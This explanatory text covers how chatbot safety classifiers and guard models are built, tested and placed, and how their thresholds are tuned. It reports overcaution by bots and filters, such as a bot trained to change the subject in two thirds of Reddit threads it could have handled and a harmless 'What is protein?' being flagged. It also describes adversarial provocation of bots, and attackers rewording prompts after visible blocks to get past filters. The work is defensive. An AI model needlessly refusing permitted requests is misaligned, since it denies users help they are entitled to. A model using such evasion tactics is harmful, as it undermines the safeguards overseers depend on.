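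Finer labels are harder for people to apply consistently. When Facebook's crowdworkers sorted messages into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and other offensive language, their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Reducing the same judgements to offensive or safe raised agreement to 0.53. Neither figure is high, though both are typical of such work. A classifier trained on these labels learns some of the annotators' disagreements along with the task, so it makes sense to use separate labels only for kinds of message that will get different replies.

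Datasets can also define the same label differently. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 research competition that asked entrants to label chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The organisers defined "unsafe" by seven hazards, which include violent crime, self-harm and hate but not ordinary swearing. Yet some of the training data they supplied came from Facebook, whose workers had marked swearing as offensive. A team that combines public datasets should first check how each one defines its labels, or the classifier will learn a mixture of definitions that matches no one's policy.

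### Paying people to provoke the bot

Facebook trained its first classifiers on three collections of text. The largest had about 150,000 Wikipedia comments, labelled for personal attacks. Another had 8,000 offensive messages that people wrote for research on chatbot safety. For the third, crowdworkers wrote 16,000 messages designed to fool a classifier, which made the examples harder and subtler. People wrote all of this text, and none of it came from conversations with a chatbot.

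For *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), Xu, Ju and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with a bot and provoke it into saying something unsafe. Each conversation lasted 14 turns, and the worker spoke first. After every reply from the bot, the worker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. At least three other workers then labelled each message.

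A bot's reply counted as unsafe if the worker in the conversation chose "at least half", or if at least half of all its raters marked it unsafe. This rule gives extra weight to that worker's judgment. A worker's own message counted as unsafe if at least half of its annotators marked it unsafe. Annotators had to score at least 70% on a test of at least ten questions.

The team collected 5,784 dialogues containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the bots had written a third of those. Workers got better at provoking the bots with practice, both within a conversation and from one to the next. When the team told workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of relying on obvious profanity, the bots produced more unsafe replies even though the workers' messages became less offensive. Those conversations are especially useful for training because a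 word list would catch little in the questions.

The table gives F1 for the unsafe class on three test sets. All the classifiers were trained on the three older collections, and the last three were also trained on the extra data shown.

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Messages written to fool a classifier | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier multi-turn classifier (2019) | 81.2 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
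| New classifier, 128 million parameters | 85.0 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| New classifier, 311 million parameters | 84.8 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| Same, plus text labelled by a classifier | 83.1 | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Same, plus adversarial dialogues, one message at a time | 83.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Same, plus adversarial dialogues with earlier messages | 83.3 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

More than doubling the classifier's size made no real difference on the adversarial dialogues. Training a new classifier on a large amount of text labelled by an existing one made no real difference either. Training on the new dialogues raised F1 from about 61 to 78.3 even when the classifier read each message alone, and including earlier messages added another 2.5 points.

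Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial element matters most. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the new dialogues also differ from the older data in containing a bot's replies. Friendly conversations with the same bots might have produced part of the gain. The team acknowledges that the new classifier also had the advantage of a test set collected in the same way as its training data. But for a developer, that advantage is part of the reason to collect such data, because a classifier does best on the kind of text it trained on. The older classifiers' scores in the Wikipedia column didn't indicate how badly they would do on conversations with bots.

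### How much of the conversation to read

In one test conversation, a user says they go to the park to see if they can take people's belongings while nobody is looking. The chatbot DialoGPT replies, "That sounds like fun." The reply isn't offensive on its own, so a classifier also needs the previous message as input.

The team varied how many messages the classifier read, counting the one it was judging, and did so separately in training and in testing. These are the F1 scores on the adversarial dialogues:

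| Messages read in training | 1 read in testing | 2 read in testing | 4 read in testing | 6 read in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.6 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| 4 | 67.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| 6 | 68.7 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 |

Most of the benefit of context comes from the immediately preceding message. Going from two messages to four adds less than a point, and six are no better than four. Performance changes far more when the classifier is given a different number of messages than it was trained on. A classifier trained on single messages loses ten points when given four, and one trained on four loses nearly thirteen when given only one. Developers who connect a ready-made classifier to a chatbot can easily make this mistake, because the software accepts whole conversations whether or not the classifier was trained on any.

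These averages probably understate how much context helps in detecting the yea-sayer effect, in which a bot agrees with something hateful. Most offensive messages are recognisable on their own, so the averages mostly reflect cases where context isn't needed. The test also stopped at six messages, so it didn't cover attacks that unfold over dozens of turns.

### Who the remark is aimed at

Detoxify would probably give "He's a lying piece of dirt" much the same score whether it was about a politician, a former boss or the bot, but a reprimand suits at most one of those cases. The Madrid team behind THAURUS wanted its socialbot to let people complain about others without reprimanding them, so Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues trained a second classifier to identify what the user was doing and whether it involved the bot.

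The offensive-content classifier was trained with SetFit, a method for training on few examples. SetFit starts with an encoder that already places sentences of similar meaning close together. It then adjusts the encoder on pairs of labelled sentences, moving pairs from the same class closer together and pairs from different classes further apart. A few hundred sentences make tens of thousands of pairs, so a small dataset provides plenty of training examples. A simple classifier then learns to assign classes from the adjusted encoder's output.

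The team picked just over 1,000 sentences from its own bot's conversations and sorted them into six classes. It trained the classifier on about 700 of them and tested it on about 300.

| Class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral comment, not addressed to the bot | 93.8% |
| Neutral question or request to the bot | 94.6% |
| Controversial or sensitive comment, not addressed to the bot | 92.2% |
| Sexual comment, not addressed to the bot | 93.7% |
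| Controversial or sensitive question or request to the bot | 95.2% |
| Sexual question or request to the bot | 89.1% |
| All six | 93.2% |

This is an impressive result for so little labelling, especially as the team's earlier attempt, on a simulated quantum computer, reached only 49.5% on four classes. But with only 300 test sentences, the 95% interval around the overall figure runs from about 90% to 96%. If the classes were of similar size, each had only about 50 test sentences, and the interval for sexual requests runs from about 78% to 95%, so the ranking of the classes means very little.

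The classes are a bigger problem, because the only ones for text addressed to the bot are questions and requests, while comments and opinions are always about something else. An insult such as "you're useless" is a comment addressed to the bot, so it fits none of the six classes. The classifier could also score well by learning to recognise questions without learning much about targets. A better test would include insults to the bot and questions about other people, and would use sentences from a later month than the training data.

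### Guard models and written policies

Small encoders are still useful in 2026 because they need little enough compute to run on every message, but many developers now use a guard model for at least some of the work. Like any language model, a guard model produces text, so developers often ask it to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe" and use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the score. This score works like an encoder's and also needs a threshold.

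Guard models differ in where their definition of harm comes from. Meta fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on its own list of harms, and the model applies that list unless the developer replaces it. Shieldstral-1.0-3B, a smaller model, was trained to apply whatever policy it receives. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a 2026 comparison, tested both on posts from the social network Bluesky. In each call, Shieldstral received the full policy, the post and a question about one of the policy's ten harm labels, so each post took ten calls. A post counted as safe only if all ten scores were below 0.5.

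Requiring all ten scores to be low flags more harmless posts than checking a single score. If each question wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, and the errors were independent, 9.6% of harmless posts would get at least one flag. The errors probably overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold that works well for one question can still be too low for ten.

A language model can also judge messages without any special training. Anthropic publishes a sample prompt in which Claude receives a message and a list of unsafe categories, then returns a yes-or-no verdict and the categories violated. The prompt is easy to adapt, but a yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who gets too many false flags has to reword the policy and test it again. Anthropic recommends a language model over a trained classifier when conditions define the classes better than examples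 do, when the classes keep changing, or when few labelled examples exist. All three apply when a developer has just banned a new subject from a chatbot's conversations.

Judging posts against a written policy is a different task from recognising harm in general, and a model that does well at one won't necessarily do well at the other. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests them separately. In one task, the model gets a community's rules and decides whether a post breaks them. A harder version also requires it to name the rule. In the other task, it gets only the post and predicts the label the benchmark's annotators chose. Without a policy, the model can only guess the annotators' threshold for harm, although examples of past decisions may help.

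A guard model may appear to follow a policy while applying its own standard of harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark of guard models for images, detects this by pairing each image with two policies that require opposite decisions and giving credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while one that answers at random scores about 25%. The method would work as well for chat messages. For example, a question about doubling a dose of painkillers should pass under a hospital pharmacist's policy and fail under a bank's.

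Specialised commercial products need such tests too. The BELLS benchmark, which varies both how harmful a message is and how heavily it is disguised, included several commercial misuse detectors, and *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that they underperformed. Training on the right kind of conversation also helps. In the 2025 competition, entrants could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best entry reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9648 on replies translated into several languages, well ahead of the organisers' baseline, Llama Guard 3 1B. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

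### Asking the model about its own conversation

Anthropic's self-assessment, introduced in June 2026, uses the chatbot's own model as the classifier. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude generates an assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. Zhang and colleagues report that, with Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the results in memory.

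Because the assessment comes after the reply, it can't stop that reply. Anthropic uses it to find misuse that other checks missed and to improve its other classifiers. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes a test of self-assessment as a live block. Attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, down from 79%, because they could learn from each block which wording to change. Hidden flags don't give attackers this information, and Anthropic can group a day's flags by account.

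The training differs from Facebook's in that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments, so people did not have to label each conversation. When Anthropic removed all the examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, the system's coverage of those harms hardly fell, according to 凤凰网. The 2020 classifiers, by contrast, did badly on any kind of text they hadn't trained on. A large model can presumably already recognize fraud and only has to learn how to report it. The drawback is that the trained model also misses what the stronger model misses.

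### What a 2% false-positive rate means

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 turns, of which 3% are offensive. Its classifier has 90% coverage and a false-positive rate of 2%.

- Offensive turns: 3% of 1,000,000 = 30,000, of which the classifier flags 90%, or 27,000.
- Harmless turns: 970,000, of which it flags 2%, or 19,400.
- Precision: 27,000 ÷ (27,000 + 19,400) = 58%.

The classifier misses 3,000 offensive turns and flags 19,400 harmless ones. If the chatbot reprimands the user after every flag, about two in five reprimands will follow a harmless turn.

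A classifier that scores well on a test set can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags in real traffic, because test sets usually contain a much larger share of offensive messages. In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test set, 36% of messages are offensive. A classifier with an F1 of 80.8 on that set could have precision and recall of 80.8% each, which implies a false-positive rate of 11%. With the same error rates, only 19% of its flags would be correct in traffic that was 3% offensive.

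The classifier would almost certainly do better in real use, since ordinary small talk is easier to judge than the harmless parts of a conversation with someone trying to provoke the bot. When people chatted normally with Facebook's bot, the classifier trained on adversarial dialogues made it change the subject in only 0.3% of its replies, compared with 2.6% for the small classifier trained on the older data. Adversarial training had therefore not made the classifier oversensitive, and the 0.3% rate was lower than either figure from the test set would have suggested.

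### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but increases misses. The second row below shows the classifier from the example, and the other rows show made-up but plausible rates for it at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Coverage | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 6% | 28,800 | 58,200 | 1,200 | 33% |
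| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 27,000 | 19,400 | 3,000 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.4% | 22,500 | 3,880 | 7,500 | 85% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.05% | 15,000 | 485 | 15,000 | 97% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids false flags on 15,520 harmless turns but misses another 4,500 offensive ones, or about 3.4 fewer false flags for each extra miss. That is probably a good trade if the bot responds to a flag by scolding the user, but probably not if it just adds a helpline to its reply.

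If the scores are calibrated, developers can work out the threshold directly. Calibrated means that of all the messages with a score of 0.8, about 80% really are offensive. A flag is then worthwhile when the expected harm of staying silent exceeds the expected harm of interrupting, which gives:

threshold = cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

The threshold for flagging a message should be 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, if a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, and 0.8 if a false flag is four times as bad as a miss.

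Raw scores are often badly calibrated, partly because training data contain far more offensive messages than live traffic does. Developers can correct for this by converting the score to odds, which are the probability of "offensive" divided by the probability of "harmless":

corrected odds = odds from the score × (live odds ÷ training odds)

The training part of the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data contains 27,225 offensive messages and 42,049 safe ones, so the odds that a message is offensive are 0.65. In traffic that is 3% offensive, the odds are 3 ÷ 97, or 0.031. If a classifier trained only on those dialogues gives a message a 0.8 probability of being offensive, the odds from that score are 4. Correcting for the lower rate in traffic gives odds of 4 × 0.031 ÷ 0.65, or 0.19, a probability of 16%. This is below even a threshold of 0.2, so the bot should not treat the message as offensive.

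The correction assumes that offensive messages look the same in training and in live use, and that harmless ones do too. They usually don't, so the team needs to check the result against labelled messages from the chatbot itself. A random sample is inefficient because only about 30 of every 1,000 turns would be offensive. If the classifier caught 27 of those 30, the share of offensive messages it catches overall could still be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The team can get a better estimate from the same amount of labelling by including extra messages with middling and high scores, then weighting the results to match the traffic. It still needs to label some low-scoring messages to find offensive ones the classifier misses.

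One threshold may not suit every user. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes filters that the company can make more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules and relax after a period with few or no violations. It also warns that the filters produce both false positives and false negatives. Base rates partly justify treating repeat violators differently. If 30% of someone's messages are offensive, the classifier from the example has a precision of 95% on them, which is high enough to allow a lower threshold. But lowering it for a user who has repeatedly been flagged by mistake would produce even more false flags, so a person should check the user's record first.

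When the possible harm is severe, a developer may accept many false flags. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that in June 2026 a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the safety filters passed the question to a weaker model. The filters were strict because Fable 5 shares the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release. A false flag does less harm when a weaker model still answers than when the user gets a refusal. It does even less when it only sends the message to a more accurate classifier, so the first stage in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* can produce more false positives than a classifier that refuses on its own.

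### Dialect, identity and culture

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose the classifier has a false-positive rate of 4% for the tenth of users who write in a particular dialect, and 1.8% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%. But if the errors are independent, a dialect speaker who sends 20 harmless messages has a 56% chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with 30% for other users.

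Such differences often begin with the labels. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that several hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity. A classifier trained on those datasets learns the association because training rewards it for predicting the annotators' labels, even when those labels are unfair. Identity terms cause a similar problem. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive messages in the training data, the word raises the scores of harmless messages too. Large language models can make the same mistake, as when Llama and Mistral both flagged the message about coming out to one's parents.

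Labelling by majority can also miss remarks that offend only members of a small group, because most annotators may see nothing wrong with them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data, and add that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States.

Sap and colleagues proposed telling annotators the likely dialect or race of the writer. In their experiment, annotators who had this information were less likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. This improves new labels but doesn't fix a classifier already trained on old ones, and it requires a reasonable guess about who wrote each message. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias around identity words, without making the classifier worse overall, by adding to the training data text from Wikipedia articles that contained those words and was presumed harmless. Some bias remained,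 and they measured it mainly on short sentences built from templates, so the result provides little evidence about dialect or about identity words missing from their list.

Deleting identity words before classification would be simpler, but the classifier would then miss much of the hate speech aimed at those groups. A team can at least measure bias against these groups by comparing false-positive rates for harmless messages that mention different ones. Detoxify's nine identity labels help to find such messages. Bias against a dialect is harder to measure because no word list or label reliably identifies the dialect, so the team may need its speakers to collect and label examples.

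Current models also cannot reliably judge what is offensive in different cultures. The 2025 competition included a test based on the customs and laws of 50 countries, in which a reply could be fine in one country and a serious violation in another. The Llama Guard baseline scored best, with a ROC-AUC of 0.5126, barely better than chance. Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the labels and a single annotator check them, so labeling errors may explain some of the poor results. But the same entrants had done very well on translated conversations, and those results gave almost no indication of how their systems would handle local norms.

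Translation can also introduce errors. The organisers compared two models as translators, and the cheaper one, GPT-4o mini, scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of quality. Human checkers then found that some of its mistakes changed whether a reply was safe, so the organisers redid the test set with GPT-4o. A team that translates English training data for a chatbot in another language should have a fluent speaker check the labels as well as the wording.

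## Placing checks before and after the model

Many developers use the same guard to check both input and output, according to *Predict, Don't React* by Kavumba and Wataoka (2026). The guard will catch different things in each position because it checks different text.

### What each check can see

An input check reads the user's whole message before the model replies, so it can catch problems that aren't visible in the reply. Suppose a user writes "I don't want to be here any more" and the model answers "Where would you rather be?" An output check that reads only the reply will pass it, because nothing in it is offensive or dangerous. An input check can recognise the user's message as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts.

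But an input check runs before there is a reply to inspect. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide to filtering on its Azure OpenAI service, gives the example of a user who asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The request passes the filters for hate, sex, violence and self-harm. The model starts to output the lyrics, and an output filter for copyrighted text stops it. An input check that blocked every request for lyrics would also block requests for songs that are out of copyright. False claims are even harder to predict from the request. ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood had been sentenced to prison could have come in reply to a question as innocent as "who is Brian Hood?"

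An output check that receives the user's message along with the reply has all the information an input check has, but it runs after the model has processed the message. This delay matters when the message is an attack, and it matters more when the chatbot can also take actions, because blocking the reply doesn't undo them. Airbnb's support assistant, for example, can trigger actions on a customer's account, according to QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026).

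When an input check wrongly flags a message, it blocks the model's answer before anyone has seen it. This mattered little with the chatbots of 2020, which often responded badly to anything sensitive. A current model would usually have answered well, so a strict input check now blocks more good answers than it used to.

### Filtering several drafts

An output check that runs on the finished reply can evaluate the complete text, but if it blocks the only draft, the chatbot can only send a prewritten reply.

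Many of those blocks will be mistakes. In *Alquist 5.0*, Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT play a badly behaved user in conversations with four open chatbots. Their classifiers flagged between 9% and 21% of the replies, depending on the chatbot, and human checkers found that about 32% of the flagged replies were harmless. A chatbot that writes one draft at a time would have changed the subject needlessly for each of these harmless replies.

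Several Alexa Prize teams reduced this loss by drafting many replies for each turn. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes one such socialbot, from the University of Southern California. It first ran the Detoxify classifier on the user's message and, if the score passed a threshold, sent a prewritten line expressing discomfort. Otherwise, a set of neural models and templates each proposed replies. Detoxify then removed the offensive ones, using the same threshold. Simpler rules removed replies that repeated earlier ones or implied that the bot lived a human life, such as a claim to have just bought groceries for dinner. A ranking model then picked the best remaining reply.

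The filters still let many unsuitable drafts through to the ranking model. Cho and colleagues labelled 59,339 drafts that had passed the filters, about seven per turn, and found 48% unsuitable. Most were presumably dull or irrelevant, faults that an offensive-content classifier can't detect.

Using one threshold for both checks was convenient, but a lower threshold for drafts than for user messages would make more sense. If the classifier wrongly removes one draft out of seven, the user gets the next best and probably notices nothing, whereas a user whose message is wrongly flagged gets a reprimand. The classifier that Amazon supplied to the teams flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart", and Cho and colleagues replaced it because of mistakes like this.

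THAURUS, the Madrid socialbot, followed much the same order in 2023. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues also filtered out off-topic drafts and kept several prewritten replies for turns when no draft passed. The team had ten generators and trained a classifier to predict which ones were worth calling, because waiting for all of them took too long. *CASPR* (2021) describes a third socialbot with this design. Its input check had to be broad because the competition rules required teams to filter sensitive remarks on a dozen subjects, including alcohol, law and religion. The team found that treating every message with a listed word as sensitive was usually excessive, so it picked phrases by hand from past conversations.

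Seven drafts from a large model cost roughly seven times as much to generate as one. A cheaper version generates a second draft only when the check blocks the first, and sends a prewritten reply if the check blocks that one too. Most users would then wait no longer than before.

### Checking a reply as it streams

Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it. Waiting to check the finished text would leave the user looking at an empty screen, so developers check the reply in pieces.

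The smallest piece a guard can check is one token, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that works at this scale. The user's message goes to the chat model and the guard at the same time, and the guard labels it. If the conversation continues, the guard receives each new token as the model produces it and rates the reply as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. It can stop a reply almost immediately, but it often has to judge an unfinished sentence. For example, it has to rate "The quickest way to kill" before the next word, "weeds", shows that the reply is harmless.

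*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead. It holds back each sentence until the guard has checked it together with the user's question and everything before it, while the model writes the next one. The user is about one sentence behind the model, but there should be no extra waiting after the first sentence as long as the guard is faster than the model.

Every additional check is another chance to stop a harmless reply by mistake. If a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of sentences and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 7% of harmless replies that are 15 sentences long. Yu and colleagues therefore count a safe reply as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point. Each cell in the table below gives the share of unsafe replies caught within two sentences, followed by that false-positive rate.

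| Test set | SentGuard, trained on partial replies | Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks each token | Qwen3Guard-Gen, made for finished replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% / 7.9% | 76.6% / 10.8% | 79.8% / 14.0% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% / 15.2% | 92.0% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 20.2% |
| XSTest | 92.3% / 4.6% | 89.7% / 3.8% | 91.0% / 5.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% / 4.5% | 52.8% / 4.0% | 71.5% / 7.9% |

Across these four sets and the team's own, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.41%. It is hardly better than its rivals at judging finished replies, with an average F1 of 88.7 against 88.5 for Qwen3Guard, so nearly all of its advantage is in catching unsafe replies sooner. The guard also reads the user's question, which may contribute as much as the reply to some of the early catches.

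A rate of 7.41% means cutting off about one safe reply in 13, which is too many for any commercial chatbot. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer mistakes, because safety test sets contain many harmless replies on alarming subjects. When reused on the team's own test set, two guards made for finished text, Qwen3Guard-Gen and Llama Guard 3, flagged 45% and 59% of the safe replies at some point. Facebook's classifiers also did worse when they received more or fewer messages than they had trained on.

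Kavumba and Wataoka train their guard on many sampled continuations of partial replies so that it can estimate whether a reply is heading toward unsafe content, rather than whether it is already unsafe. The larger version reached an F1 of 81.9 on streamed replies, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and 88.2 on user messages, compared with 86.7. These gains are small, and forecasting risks stopping a reply that was about to end in a refusal or a warning.

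### What the user sees when a reply stops

By default, Microsoft's service holds text back until the filter has cleared it, then releases it in chunks. Developers who find this too slow can choose an asynchronous filter, which lets the text through at once and checks it afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending passage. It strongly recommends that the application act on these warnings, for example by hiding text it has already displayed.

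With the asynchronous filter, users may see a paragraph appear and then vanish, much as ChatGPT's users did when they asked about David Mayer. By then they may have read it or taken a screenshot. A voice assistant can't take back what it has already said. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing, and the default filter for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

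When a guard checks text before release and blocks some of it, the reply stops, perhaps after several good sentences. Users may take this for a crash unless the developer adds an explanation. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warns that the company's API returns the partial text and a refusal code, but no message for the user. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a response that also includes a category such as "cyber" and a sentence of explanation. The API still reports the request as successful, so a developer who monitors only error rates won't notice that replies are being cut short.

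Developers need a curated response for this situation in particular. "Let's talk about something else" makes little sense below half a recipe.

### Facebook's two-stage experiment

In 2020, Xu and colleagues measured how much an input check and an output check together improve a chatbot. They used a version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on Reddit discussions and crowdworkers' conversations without any safety training. When a classifier flagged either the user's message or the bot's draft, the bot proposed a new topic, chosen at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. In one test, a user said that old people were gross. The unguarded bot agreed, while the guarded one offered to talk about the musician Gary Numan.

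The team had each version of BlenderBot reply to the same 180 conversations, in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke various bots. Three people judged the safety of every reply. To measure engagingness, other people read pairs of friendly conversations, one with a guarded bot and one with the unguarded bot, and chose which bot they would rather talk to for a long time. A score of 50% means they had no preference.

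| Guard | Acceptable replies to provocation | Subject changed in ordinary chat | Preferred to the unguarded bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Earlier classifier (2019) | 78.2% | 4.9% | 55% |
| New classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| New classifier, plus training text labelled by a classifier | 83.9% | 0.3% | 51% |
| Classifier trained on adversarial dialogues | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
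| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| New classifier and topic classifier | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |
| Adversarial classifier and topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

The topic classifier looks for politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual or romantic matters, whether or not anyone is being offensive.

The best single classifier cut unacceptable replies from 81 to 10 out of 180, and replies that the judges thought most people would find unsafe from 22 to 1. A bot that always changed the subject would also do very well on this test, but the third column shows that the bot with the adversarial classifier rarely did so in ordinary chat.

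Only the topic classifier on its own made the bot significantly less engaging, though scores of 45% and 47% are compatible with a small loss of engagement from the other guards. The preference scores also look noisy. Adding the new classifier to the topic classifier raised the score from 37% to 50%, although both versions changed the subject equally often. Xu and colleagues could not explain the increase.

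The 94.4% figure is probably too optimistic for a live chatbot, because the test again resembled the classifier's training data and the provocations were fixed in advance. Real attackers can reword a message after each change of subject.

### Training safety into the model

Xu and colleagues recommended the two-stage design but didn't think it should be permanent. A separate classifier takes extra computing power and makes an open model harder to share, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. They argued that a chatbot should eventually understand for itself that what it is about to say is unsafe.

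Some ways of building safety into the model barely worked. Blocking listed words while the bot composed replies to Reddit threads reduced the share of replies that a classifier flagged from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another. The reductions were small because the bot could be just as unpleasant using words that weren't listed.

Their "baked-in" method uses the classifier during training and then discards it. Wherever the classifier flags the last message in an example conversation, or the reply that the model is supposed to learn, the training software replaces that reply with a change of subject. In one Reddit exchange, somebody writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and gets the answer "I accept that I hate you too." The software replaces that answer with an offer to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. The model then trains on the altered examples. Deleting such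 exchanges would be easier, but the model would have no examples of how to respond to an offensive user, and these models often copied the user's language.

The baked-in bot gave acceptable replies to 75.6% of the provocations, far more than the original bot's 55% but fewer than the 87.2% that the same classifier achieved as a separate layer. With the classifier that had learned from automatically labelled text, the figures were 78.3% baked in and 83.9% as a separate layer. Training a new model from scratch with altered examples gave 68.3%. None of these versions was significantly less engaging than the original, and they changed the subject in at most 0.5% of ordinary replies. But when the team taught the bot a single noncommittal apology in place of the new topics, only 40% of users preferred that version to the original.

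The team could give the altered examples more or less weight in training. These are the results on Reddit threads, which are much rougher than ordinary chat:

| Weight of altered examples | Replies flagged as unsafe | Replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | 10.0% | – |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

The bot became safer mainly by changing the subject more often. The team chose a weight of 1.5, at which the bot changed the subject in two thirds of the Reddit threads. The classifier flagged only 16.5% of the human replies in those threads, so the bot was almost certainly avoiding many that it could have handled. In friendly conversations, it changed the subject only 0.2% of the time. A developer who wanted a different balance would have had to retrain the model, whereas a separate classifier can be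 adjusted by moving its threshold.

### Choosing between a layer and training

Safety training has improved so much since 2020 that the size of the gap in Facebook's results is a poor guide to current models. Unlike a classifier, a well-trained model can also answer the harmless part of a request and explain why it is leaving out the rest. The training stays with the model even in products whose developers never thought about safety. But people who have an open model's weights can remove it with further training.

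The best argument for separate layers is that developers can change them quickly. When Airbnb meets a new attack, it can first add a pattern to a blocklist, then adjust the prompt of a language model that acts as a check, and later train a classifier. According to QCon San Francisco's summary, these fixes go out as configuration changes, without waiting for retraining. Changing a large model's behaviour takes much longer and may alter its answers to unrelated questions.

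Separate layers are also easier to monitor. Anthropic's API labels a refusal by one of its classifiers but returns the model's own refusals as ordinary text, so a developer needs another check to count them.

There is a good case for adding a guard to a safety-trained model, as long as the two make different mistakes. In Facebook's test, the new classifier removed 72% of the original bot's unacceptable replies. Xu and colleagues didn't test it on the baked-in bot's replies, but if it had removed the same share of the unacceptable ones, only about 7% of replies would have been unacceptable. The real figure would have been higher, because the baked-in bot had learned from that same classifier and had probably learned its mistakes too. A guard that learned from different data is therefore a better choice.

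The largest developers now combine these checks. A request to Claude through Anthropic's API can fail in three ways. Validation can reject the input with an error, a classifier can stop the reply while it streams, or the model can refuse in its own words. When a classifier stops a reply, the developer can send the request to another Claude model, since retrying the same model usually leads to another refusal. Airbnb uses fixed rules to undo disguises and encoding tricks before any model reads the text. Trained classifiers then check both the customer's message and the assistant's draft for harmful content and attempts to manipulate the assistant. Neither company's account covers how much each layer adds, which Facebook measured in its experiment with BlenderBot.

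### What stays in the conversation history

A language model's only record of a conversation is the text it receives with each new message. If the guard sends a curated response and the software doesn't add it to that text, the model has no record of what the user was just told. Suppose the bot responds to a remark about old people by offering to talk about Gary Numan, and the user asks "who's that?" Without the offer in the history, the model receives only the remark and the question, and can't tell whom the user means. Xu and colleagues therefore added every change of subject to the history, so that the bot could respond naturally to whatever came next. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues did the same with the scripted opening of THAURUS, so that the neural generators could build on what the user had said there.

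Airbnb removes blocked messages from the conversation history so that they can't influence later replies. Anthropic requires developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered a classifier, or to clear the whole conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue, presumably because the classifier finds the same text each time.

If the software removes the message but keeps the curated response, the bot appears to decline a request that nobody made. Replacing the message with a short neutral note, such as "the user asked for something the assistant can't help with", would prevent this without repeating the attack. The software should also leave out any draft that the guard blocked, including the part the user saw before the reply stopped, because the model might otherwise continue it.

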